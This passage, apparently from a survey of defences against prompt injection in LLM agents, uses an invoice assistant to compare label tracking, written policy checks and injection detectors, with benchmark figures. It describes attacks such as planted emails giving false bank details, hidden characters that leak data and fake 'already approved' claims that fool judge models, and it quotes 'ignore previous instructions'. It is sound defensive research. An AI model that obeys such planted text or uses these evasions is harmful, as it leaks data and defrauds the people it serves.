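The papers used different models and test settings, so their results cannot be ranked against each other. In *The Same Zero*, the tool filter stopped every attack but left the agent unable to do most of its work. Zero successful attacks in 576 tests is also consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.7%. The filter would offer the invoice assistant little protection, because the assistant needs `send_email` for its ordinary work and the filter would therefore leave that tool enabled.

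In SPA's tests, turning on label checks lowered task completion by 24 percentage points and prevented only four successful attacks, all in banking. About 53% of the runs stopped at a check, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual way of measuring this loss. Earlier papers required the protected agent to finish without human help, but compared it with an unprotected agent whose every action was treated as approved. In their own tests, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without asking. Adding label checks to the same agent raised that to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. So labels let an agent finish more tasks on its own at a company that already requires approvals, but a company that would otherwise let its agent run unchecked loses some completed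 tasks.

### Recovering the lost tasks

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, which adds a planner to FIDES that has access to the labels and rules. The planner can avoid opening a hostile email when the task doesn't require its contents. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. In a test with another model, o4-mini, that allowed human approvals, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

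Some of the reduction in approvals comes from endorsement, in which a person declares a piece of untrusted text trustworthy. If an email lists ten things to do, a clerk can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email is hostile, the clerk has then approved everything in it.

Prudentia also stopped every attack on WASP, a test of agents that use web browsers, without asking for any approvals. The user's tasks in WASP were posting a comment and upvoting a post. These are easier to do safely than answering email because the agent doesn't need to read what strangers have written.

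Other designs let an agent continue after a block. In *APPA* (2026), by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, the software looks for a permitted way forward, such as approval of the exact call that was blocked. It can also start a disposable branch of the agent to read an untrusted file. The branch returns an answer from a fixed list, and the main agent avoids the restrictions that reading the file would have brought. A hostile file can still make the branch pick the wrong answer. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and none of its 1,320 guarded runs ended in a successful attack. The tests used AgentThreatBench and a set of company workflows, so they don't show whether APPA would beat FIDES on AgentDojo.

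*ATrust* (2026) starts with a narrow set of trusted information and adds more as the task needs it. It completed more tasks under attack than an unprotected agent in eight of ten settings, but between 0.18% and 4.48% of attacks still succeeded. The upper figure is about one attempt in 22, and an attacker can easily send that many emails.

In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent reads untrusted text and passes short hints to a second agent that acts, and a detector screens each hint. The paper calls the system secure by design, but this claim assumes that short injections rarely work on the newest models. The system's security therefore still depends on how well a model resists an attack.

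### What still gets through

The rule above can still let the assistant send false information to a permitted reader. Suppose a fraudster emails the accounts department, copies in Acme, and plants an instruction to tell Acme that the department has new bank details for refunds. Because Acme received the fraudster's email, Acme counts as a permitted reader of anything derived from that email. The rule therefore allows the assistant to send Acme the false details from the department's real address. Requiring a trusted context as well would prevent this, but it would also block replies whenever the planner had read the supplier's email.

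Secrets can leak inside a legitimate message too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that when a quarantined model drafts a reply, it can use invisible characters to hide any sensitive data it was given in the text. Reader labels help only if some of the data that went into the draft is off limits to the recipient.

In some tasks, the steps depend on what the email says. A supplier may ask for a copy of one invoice, a correction to another and a call from the finance director, and no program written beforehand would contain exactly those steps. The designer can write a branch of the program for each option on a short list, such as "payment date", "copy of invoice" and "pass to a clerk", and let the quarantined model choose from the list. An attacker who writes the email can then influence which branch runs but can't add a new one.

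The designs also treat the user's request as trusted. If a clerk pastes a hostile email into the request, the planner will read it as an order. In a multi-agent system, the request may come from another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an injection hidden in a database that reaches an email agent's planner this way and causes private data to be sent to the attacker. Labels would not have stopped OpenAI's example agent from renewing the document-signing subscription, because it acted on the company's own data and misjudged its task. Kolluri and colleagues exclude such errors from their guarantee, along with malicious tool descriptions.

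### Products and the work of labelling

Microsoft has included FIDES as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, its kit for building agents, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). When a developer turns it on, the framework by default hides untrusted results from the main model and has a quarantined model process them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs from the command line, also has experimental label checks, but Microsoft says they don't yet cover all tools or MCP servers other than GitHub's.

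GitHub's MCP server can now label its results, marking issues from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as private. An agent that has read both can't post publicly on its own, which blocks the attack in Willison's GitHub example. The server also labels everything in a private repository as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted in a stranger's text.

Most other tools come without labels, so someone has to add them. For each tool on a new server, Microsoft's experimental gateway needs a description of the output, a function that works out the labels, and a policy. Small mismatches can disable a check without anyone noticing. In *The Same Zero*, a check on email recipients never ran on an email because it looked for fields with names such as `recipient` and `to`, while AgentDojo's email tool used `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`.

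The default for unlabelled tools is therefore important. Kravchenko and colleagues treat an unlabelled tool's output as unknown and block any call whose check depends on a label the system can't establish. Microsoft's Agent Framework currently treats such output as trusted and public. If the accounts department forgot to label `read_inbox`, a stranger's email would count as trusted, and the assistant could act on it.

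## Checking each tool call against written rules before it runs

Labels record where data came from and who may read it. Many company rules depend on other facts, such as how many emails the assistant has sent in the past hour or whether an invoice is in dispute. A policy engine can enforce these rules without using a model, so it always makes the same decision when given the same call and the same facts.

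Software that checks each tool call against written rules already exists. Writing rules that match what the company wants is harder, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

### From proposal to decision

Suppose the assistant has read an email from Acme, and the model proposes a reply with an invoice attached. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a careful procedure for checking such a call. Applied to the invoice assistant, with a third possible answer added, it would look like this:

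1. The model produces the call, and the harness holds it. At this stage the call is untrusted data.
2. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form.
3. The harness fetches the facts that the rules need from the systems that hold them, such as Acme's registered domain from the supplier database. If an email claims that the finance director has approved a request, the claim has no effect, because text in a tool result never counts as evidence.
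4. The policy engine applies the rules and returns allow, deny or ask.
5. On "allow", the harness records that it is about to run the call, runs it, and then records the outcome. Because the record comes first, a retry can't make the same payment twice when the first attempt has timed out and nobody knows whether it went through.
6. On "deny", the harness returns an error to the model, which can try something else.
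7. On "ask", the harness waits for a person. The approval covers only that exact call, works once, and lapses if the relevant data change in the meantime.

LeanGuard returns only allow or deny, and treats a person's confirmation as one of the facts to fetch. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that can return allow, deny or ask. A later section covers which calls deserve an "ask", which is a question about people's attention.

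When several rules match a call, their order can decide the outcome. Agentao applies its fixed prohibitions first, then any prohibitions set for the current run, then the rules of the application it is built into. Within that last group, it follows the first rule that matches. If a rule that allows all email is listed above one that requires confirmation before emailing outsiders, the second rule never takes effect.

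Under Agentao's published procedure, a call that matches no rule runs unless someone has marked its tool as needing confirmation, so a tool could run freely if everyone forgot to write a rule for it. LeanGuard refuses calls that match no rule, which is safer.

A check must also keep refusing a bad call when the agent proposes it again. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which returns a doubtful call to the agent with an explanation. After two such returns for a call that changes data, the next proposal runs unchecked. This limit keeps the agent from getting stuck, and JevAct seems to help with honest mistakes. On a set of telecom support tasks, the share that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. But if a hostile email got the model to propose the same data-changing call three times, the third would run, so JevAct can improve reliability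 but shouldn't serve as a security control.

### What a rule can depend on

| Basis of the rule | Example for the invoice assistant | What the engine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Never call `delete_email` | The call alone |
| Arguments | Send email only to the supplier's domain | The call and a supplier list |
| System state | Don't give a payment date for a disputed invoice | The current record from the accounts system |
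| Earlier actions | Open an invoice before giving its payment date | A reliable history of the session |

Rules on tool names are the easiest to write and check, but they can only allow or block a tool entirely. The invoice assistant needs `send_email`, so most of its protection has to come from the other three kinds of rule.

LeanGuard rules can refer to the past in three ways: they can check whether something was true at the previous relevant event, whether it happened at least once, or whether it has held continuously since some event. Each check can be limited to a single customer or record. Without that limit, an assistant that had opened Birch's invoice would satisfy a rule meant to make it open Acme's.

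### A policy for send_email

Companies can write such rules in a general programming language or in one made for the purpose. Cedar, which Amazon developed, uses `permit` and `forbid` statements. It allows a request only if at least one `permit` matches and no `forbid` does. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine that also works with Kubernetes, Envoy and other infrastructure software. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, chose Rego for their experiments partly because people who don't program can read it.

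A Rego rule can return any value, which makes it easy to include "ask". This policy limits the assistant's email by recipient domain, attachment source and rate:

```
package invoice_assistant

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    email_ok
    input.facts.sent_last_hour < 50
}

decision := "ask" if {
    email_ok
    input.facts.sent_last_hour >= 50
}

email_ok if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
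    count(input.recipients) > 0
    every r in input.recipients { r.domain == input.facts.supplier_domain }
    every a in input.attachments { a.folder == input.facts.supplier_folder }
}
```

For a rule to apply, every line inside its braces must be true. The harness fills in `input.facts` for the supplier whose email started the task and looks up each attachment's folder in the document store. If the mail log is down and the harness can't supply `sent_last_hour`, neither of the first two rules applies and the decision stays at "deny".

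| Proposed email | Facts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| To `accounts@acme.example`, with invoice 1042 | Acme's domain, Acme's folder, 12 emails in the last hour | Allow |
| To `someone@elsewhere.example`, with the price spreadsheet | Wrong domain, wrong folder, 12 emails in the last hour | Deny |
| To `accounts@acme.example`, with no attachment | Acme's domain, 50 emails in the last hour | Ask |

For the policy to work, the harness must put copied and blind-copied addresses into `recipients`, or the domain rule will miss them. It must also count emails being sent as well as those already sent, or two calls checked at the same moment could both pass as the fiftieth. If a small supplier uses a public mail provider, the rule should compare the full address, because millions of other people use the same domain.

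The policy also doesn't check the body of the email, so the assistant could type the negotiated prices into a message to Acme without attaching anything. If the spreadsheet has reader labels, they would catch this.

### LeanGuard: what the proof covers

LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. There are three kinds of rule. Permits (*p*) mark a call as belonging to an authorised class, requirements (*r*) add conditions, and prohibitions (*f*) block it. The decision is:

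> allow if and only if (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no errors

A tool call may run only if at least one applicable permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable prohibition holds, and the engine can evaluate all of these rules. A broad permit therefore can't cancel a requirement, whatever order the rules come in.

The last condition deals with missing evidence. Suppose a rule forbids sending anything to a supplier under investigation, and the supplier's record fails to load. A simple engine might find no sign of an investigation and allow the email. LeanGuard distinguishes "false" from "could not be evaluated", and denies the call in the second case.

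Sankar and colleagues proved that the decision-making code matches a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so it adds no delay to each call. The proof rules out bugs in that code, but it assumes that the fetched facts are true and that every consequential call reaches the check. It also can't show that the rules are the right ones, since a policy that let the assistant email price lists to strangers would have the same proof.

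### What LeanGuard cost in two tests

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. They wrote 45 rules for the agent's 43 tools and ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen models. They then tested it on DTap, a platform for attacking agents, in seven domains including medicine, finance and travel. "Feedback" in the table means the agent learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, instead of only a refusal.

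| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | Not tested | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | Not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | Not tested | 3.8% |

The zeros in the first row are guaranteed, because LeanGuard's own policy defines which calls count as forbidden. Of the 33 calls, 30 broke a rule about the state of a record or the order of events, and the other three broke outright prohibitions, such as limits on cancelling a flight. Checks on tool names and the format of the arguments would have caught none of these calls. The true number of forbidden calls is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether a customer had agreed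 to each change.

LeanGuard caused a fairly small drop in scores on τ²-bench. The loss of 3.8 percentage points with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss of 1.8 points with feedback could be. Retail tasks accounted for the drop. One retail rule that was stricter than the benchmark's own policy helped block 158 calls, which may explain some of it. Feedback raised the share of denied actions that agents later completed, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%.

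The much larger loss on DTap came from the researchers' choice of permissions. In τ²-bench, the rules let an agent change an order once the customer had confirmed. In DTap, the session had permission to read the customer's records and public data but not to write anything, and no one could approve a write. Agents failed 1,918 harmless cases under LeanGuard that they had solved without it. In 992 of these, all medical, LeanGuard had blocked patient registration, so almost none of the later steps could work. Another 810 needed some other write, such as a booking, a trade or an email. Only 103 first failed because LeanGuard couldn't determine a call's effect or lacked some other evidence.

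Telecom is a useful comparison because its harmless tasks rarely required write operations. Agents there completed 75.3% of tasks with the guard and 75.1% without it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with the guard.

The read-only policy also makes the security results look better than they otherwise would. It blocked all bank transfers, whether an attacker or a customer wanted them, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would distinguish between the two if transfers were allowed. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge this. An invoice assistant under such a policy would resist most attacks but couldn't reply to suppliers.

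In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard let through no calls that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

LeanGuard can also look for a permitted version of a refused call. For 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument value, it found a correction and proved that the rules allowed it. The most common correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search on recorded sessions, so they don't yet know whether agents would do better with it.

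### Who writes the rules, and when

In LeanGuard, a model drafts the rules from a written policy, people correct them, and they stay fixed while the agent runs. Other systems divide the work differently:

| System | Form of the rules | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Permits, requirements and prohibitions in Lean | A model drafts and people correct, before use |
| AgentSpec | A trigger, a condition and an action to enforce | The agent's developers or users, before use |
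| Progent | Permitted tool names and argument values | A model, for each task, with updates during the task |
| ActGov | Conditions on a fixed set of facts about the call | A model drafts, a solver checks and administrators confirm, before use |

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is closest to conventional practice. Someone has to think of each rule in advance. For example, a rule might trigger whenever the agent calls `send_email`, check whether the recipient is outside the company, and stop the call if so.

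*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a new policy for each user request and revise it as the agent learns more. This is meant to keep the rules narrow enough for a single request. For example, a policy for summarizing unread emails can forbid the agent from sending any, although another request might require it.

A hostile email could persuade the model to loosen the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raised this objection, apparently to an earlier version of Progent. In the current version, a solver (software that settles logical questions exactly) compares each new policy with the old one. An update that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but any that adds permissions needs approval. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that only 6%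 of updates needed approval.

The guarantee covers only changes to the first policy, though. If the model makes that policy too broad, the solver won't flag it. A company could also configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which would remove the protection.

Rules derived from a request may also omit the company's own rules. For example, a customer may ask for a refund that the shop's policy rules out, and rules written to fulfil that request could well permit it. Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on τ²-bench and found calls that LeanGuard's policy forbids in 36 of 1,390 runs, compared with 28 without a guard. The difference could be due to chance, but Progent didn't reduce the number of runs with forbidden calls.

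In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes rules before deployment, based on descriptions of the tools, records of ordinary tasks and examples of attacks. A solver then searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would break a fixed safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators then review the rules, which do not change after that.

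On AgentDojo, ActGov stopped every attack with four different models. With one of them, DeepSeek-v4-pro, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. On AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions in other people's text, it fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, compared with 21.7% for Progent. ActGov had an advantage in that comparison because its rules came from half of the benchmark's own cases, while the other systems were not prepared on any of them.

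Results were much worse on unfamiliar work. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of harmless tasks. The accounts department would probably need to revise the rules before giving its assistant a new duty.

ActGov also relies on a language model for some of the facts its rules use, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The model picks each value from a fixed list. If it picks the wrong value, ActGov still applies its rules exactly, but to a wrong fact.

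### Which rules a check can guarantee

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies any check of this kind could enforce, however well someone builds it. His example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must never exceed a set amount in a day.
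- After the user revokes access, it must send nothing more.

A check can fully guarantee the last two rules. Each can only be broken by a single identifiable action, such as the transfer that goes over the limit, and the check's records are enough to show that this action would break the rule. Ray proves that a check with correct facts can enforce a rule without ever blocking a permitted action if and only if the rule meets these conditions.

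A check that runs before each tool call can't reliably enforce a rule such as "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because when the agent proposes a payment, no one knows whether a confirmation will follow. If the check allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that would have confirmed. With reversible actions, software could hold the payment and release it together with the confirmation, but this isn't possible when the check must allow or block each irreversible call before it runs. The company can often choose a slightly different rule that a check can enforce, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", although the last payment may still go unconfirmed.

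No check can guarantee that every supplier gets a reply, because a check can stop the assistant from acting but can't make it act.

The rule about personal data has a different problem. A specific email violates it, but a person or a program has to judge whether the text contains personal data. A classifier will sometimes miss personal data and sometimes flag harmless text. Lowering one error rate generally raises the other, and adding software around the classifier can't avoid this trade-off unless it brings in new information.

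Misses also accumulate. If a classifier misses a fraction β of violations and an attacker makes H independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

> 1 − (1 − β)^H

At a miss rate of 5%, ten attempts give the attacker a 40% chance.

Ray measured the trade-off between missing harmful instructions and blocking harmless ones, testing 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo. When he set the threshold to keep misses below 5%, every judge blocked everything. At 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The small sample makes these thresholds cautious, and the instructions lacked the context of a real session, so a judge in use might do better. But an attacker can also make a judge miss more. Adding a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points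 for eight of the 11 judges in that test.

Refusals also change what an agent does next. In one set of 389 paired runs, a judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the judge was on. Replaying old sessions through a new check can't reveal such cases, because the agent's calls were never refused in those sessions.

Before using a policy, a company would like to know whether each rule can ever take effect. Ray shows that software can always determine this for a restricted language that still covers spending caps, quotas and revoked access. No program can determine it in every case for a language with two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. This is a good reason to prefer a simple rule language, even if a few rules become awkward to write.

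### From a company's prose to correct rules

Most companies already have their rules in prose, in handbooks and contracts, and a model can translate some of them into code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested this on 372 written access rules. With a single prompt, a model produced correct Rego for 15.3% of them. The share rose to 50.3% when they had the model first extract the parts of each rule, such as who may do what to which record and under what condition, then checked those parts against a list of valid terms and tested the code. They counted code as correct if it compiled, met style checks and passed tests of calls it should allow and refuse. They note that passing doesn't prove the code means the same as the written rule.

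Many of the errors made the rules too loose. With the single prompt, the model got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong. Often it set the default to "no" but left out the prohibition itself. Such code looks safe on its own, but if another rule lets the assistant email suppliers, nothing stops it from emailing them the price list. The model also dropped the ownership condition from 60% of the rules that had one. For example, "The assistant may send a supplier its own invoices" would become permission to send a supplier any invoice. The structured method got all the ownership conditions and 87.5% of the prohibitions right.

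Errors like these are hard to find by examining the form of a policy. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the developers of Text2NGAC, an earlier translation system, added errors to correct policies and ran five structural tests, which caught 9.2% of the errors. In the paper's own method, the model fills in a small fixed template, ordinary software builds the policy from it, and the result is then checked against the original sentence.

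A written policy sometimes leaves out a step that a person would take for granted. When JevAct's developers had a model turn a telecom policy into checks, the instruction to enable roaming became "roaming is on, or the user is not travelling". An agent could pass this check without ever asking about travel. The developers had to tell the model to treat any condition that had not been discussed as unresolved.

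People who correct the rules by hand also miss requirements. In the τ²-bench test, a second model checked the sessions against the original prose policy. It flagged 9.7% of sessions without a guard and 6.5% under LeanGuard with feedback. An audit of the 88 sessions flagged under LeanGuard found that the second model was often wrong, but also that some requirements were missing from the rules, such as not handing a customer to a human agent too early.

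The accounts department can reduce these errors by writing examples for each rule, including at least one call that must pass and one that must fail, and having the person responsible for the policy confirm them. That person can say whether Birch should receive Acme's invoice even if they can't read Rego. Running the rules on records of past work before they block anything will reveal many that are too strict, but probably not those that are too loose, because past work may contain no attacks.

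Some written instructions can't be translated exactly into rules for tool calls. "Don't send confidential information to suppliers" is a reasonable instruction to a clerk, but no field in the `send_email` call records whether its text is confidential. The department can require attachments to come from the supplier's folder, as the policy above does. For prices typed into the body, it needs either labels that stay attached to the data or a detector that scans the text.

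## Filtering what the agent reads and what it sends

A rule can stop the assistant from writing to a stranger, but it can't detect whether an email to Acme mentions the prices negotiated with Birch, or whether an email from Acme contains an attack. Those checks require examining the text, which companies usually leave to detectors that give each text a score. A filter combines a detector with a response, such as blocking any email that scores above 0.5.

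Filters are popular because a company can add one without changing the agent or its model. But they miss some attacks and block some legitimate work. A detector's score on a public test is also often a poor guide to how well it will work on a particular agent's mail.

### Where to scan

| Text | What a detector can look for | Example from the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Direct injection, forbidden requests | A clerk pastes in a supplier's hostile email |
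| Retrieved email or file | Planted instructions | An email asks for the price spreadsheet |
| Tool description | Planted instructions | A new calendar tool tells the model to copy invoices into every invitation |
| Tool result | Planted instructions, data the agent doesn't need | An invoice lookup returns bank details along with the due date |
| Tool arguments | Confidential data on its way out | The body of a `send_email` call contains prices |
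| Final answer | Confidential data, links and images | A summary for the clerk includes an image whose address carries data |

An email fetched with `read_inbox` is a tool result, so a scan of tool results covers email too. In other products, software may retrieve documents and add them to the prompt before the model calls any tool, and that scan would miss them. agentgateway (2026), which makes a gateway for agent traffic, lists a check that runs just before each model call and can inspect the messages and tool definitions together.

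Filters designed for chatbots often check only the request and the answer. *Silent Egress* (2026) tracked an agent's network traffic and found that the agent could leak sensitive data through tool calls without any sign of the leak in its visible output.

Microsoft's Foundry platform can scan user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output, though the two tool scans are still in preview. An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. An administrator who turns on a scan for the model can therefore unknowingly switch it off for the agent by giving the agent a guardrail without that scan.

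### Types of detector and the delay they add

The simplest detector is a list of keywords or regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. For example, a regular expression can find international bank account numbers by matching two letters, two digits and up to 30 more characters. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* suggests patterns for known attack phrases, secrets and unwanted wording. Such patterns run almost instantly and always give the same result for the same text, but an attacker can avoid them by rephrasing.

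Trained classifiers learn from examples labelled as attacks or harmless text, and return a score for new text. Many have fewer than 300 million parameters, which is small compared with most language models. These classifiers can't follow instructions in the text, but an attacker can still look for wording that scores low.

A language model can also act as a judge. The harness gives it the user's request and the text or action being checked, and the model decides whether they fit together. The judge can use context that a small classifier lacks, but it is slower and is itself open to prompt injection. Its verdicts may also vary between runs. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) ran one small judge model three times on the same tool calls. Agreement between runs was about 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to the article, the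 judge's developers hadn't trained it for that task.

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, timed Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifiers on a data-centre graphics processor, and Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, timed the smaller one on another machine:

| Detector | Delay per check |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier using short runs of characters (Corll) | Under 1 ms |
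| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters (Chennabasappa and colleagues) | 19 ms |
| The same model (Corll) | 49 ms median, 324 ms at the 95th percentile |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters (Chennabasappa and colleagues) | 92 ms |
| Llama 4 Maverick as a judge (Chennabasappa and colleagues) | 0.9 and 1.5 seconds in one example |

A judge that takes a second or more per action would add at least ten seconds to a task with ten tool calls. Someone chatting with an agent will notice that delay, unlike a supplier waiting for an email.

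Corll argues that the detector that runs on every request should be fast and shouldn't be a model that can follow instructions in the text it checks. In a test of 524 examples, a linear classifier caught 96.0% of attacks, compared with 44.4% for the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2. But Corll curated both the training and test data, which probably favoured the linear classifier.

### What to do with flagged text

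When a filter flags text, the harness usually blocks it, either by dropping the text or by stopping the task. A false alarm can therefore leave an honest supplier without a reply.

Redacting removes only the sensitive part, for instance by replacing an account number with "[bank account]". It works well for personal data and secrets, but not for a planted instruction, which may be spread through the whole email.

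Stripping removes risky elements, such as images, links and invisible characters, whether or not a detector has flagged them. An agent rarely needs these elements to answer a question such as when a payment is due.

A filter can leave suspicious text in place and add a warning so that the model treats it with caution. Anthropic does this in its auto mode, which lets Claude take many actions without asking for approval. A detector scans tool outputs and, when one looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, adds a warning before the output reaches the model. A false alarm does little harm because the task can continue, but the protection depends on the model heeding the warning.

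Companies often want to test a detector by recording what it would have blocked. Microsoft's Foundry allows this for models but not yet for agents, where a control that flags something also blocks it.

### LlamaFirewall: a classifier and a judge

LlamaFirewall is an open-source set of filters that Meta uses in its own products. It calls its detectors scanners, as F5 has called its detection rules. Two of them deal with prompt injection, and in the invoice assistant they would work like this:

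1. Prompt Guard 2 scans the email that `read_inbox` returns. If it flags an attack, the harness drops the email before the model receives it.
2. If the attack gets through, the model may propose opening the price spreadsheet. AlignmentCheck, which Meta describes as experimental, gives a judge model the clerk's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed call.
3. If the judge decides that the call pursues some other goal, the harness stops the task before the call runs.

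Prompt Guard 2 checks only for explicit tricks, such as "ignore previous instructions". The first version was designed to detect any attempt to redirect an agent, but it had no information about what the user wanted, so it flagged too much harmless text. The narrower version may well miss an attack worded as a polite email request for "the current price list, for our auditors".

AlignmentCheck has a better chance of stopping that attack, because opening the price list has nothing to do with payment dates. But it prompts its judge to give the agent the benefit of the doubt, so an email giving Acme false bank details might pass as an ordinary reply. To protect the judge from injection, AlignmentCheck shows it the agent's reasoning and actions but not the tool results. An attacker's text can still reach the judge if the agent repeats it.

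Chennabasappa and colleagues ran both scanners on recorded AgentDojo sessions from ten models:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with almost no reduction in completed work. But every attack used the same template, a message claiming to contain important instructions, so the results reveal little about other wordings. The test also used recorded sessions, which can't show what an agent would do after a refusal.

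The judge has to be a capable model. In Meta's own test, Llama 4 Maverick detected over 83% of attacks with a 2.5% false-positive rate. Much smaller judges also blocked attacks on AgentDojo, but they blocked a lot of ordinary work too.

### False alarms on ordinary tool results

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on the kind of text they would receive inside an agent. AgentDojo and τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer service test used for LeanGuard, both come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attack, so every output was certain to be harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks.

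To create attacked outputs, Liu planted instructions where a stranger could plausibly write, such as a calendar entry or a product name, and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as attacked if it differed from the clean version. Liu's first attempt searched for the attack text instead, but it mislabelled many attacked outputs as harmless because AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats results.

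This table shows false alarms at each detector's default threshold. For the last three columns, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is an older test that hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
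|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

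Across both agent tests, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 93.1% (JasperLS on τ-bench). Much of the flagged text contained no instructions. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message containing only a notice that a password had been updated.

A low false-positive rate on ordinary prose didn't predict a low rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs, which are structured records with field names and punctuation. In one test, removing the field names cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. The accounts department should therefore test a detector on emails exactly as `read_inbox` returns them, not on messages copied from a mail program.

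Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 outputs, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that it almost never raises one. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.9% would still have about a one-in-20 chance of flagging none of them.

### From error rates to stopped tasks and alerts

A task usually involves several tool outputs, and Liu counts it as stopped if the detector flags any of them. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction p of harmless outputs, each one passes with probability 1 − p. For a task with n independent outputs, the chance that the detector flags at least one is:

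> share of tasks stopped = 1 − (1 − p)^n

AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs. For ProtectAI v2, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5, or about 71%, close to the measured 69.1%. For PIGuard it also gives about 71%, well above the measured 59.8%, probably because false alarms tended to fall in the same tasks. The formula gives a useful first estimate, but it can be too high for a detector that keeps flagging the same kind of record.

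| False-positive rate per output | 4 outputs | 20 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% of tasks stopped | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

A detector that works for the invoice assistant, which makes a few calls per email, could therefore make a long-running research agent useless.

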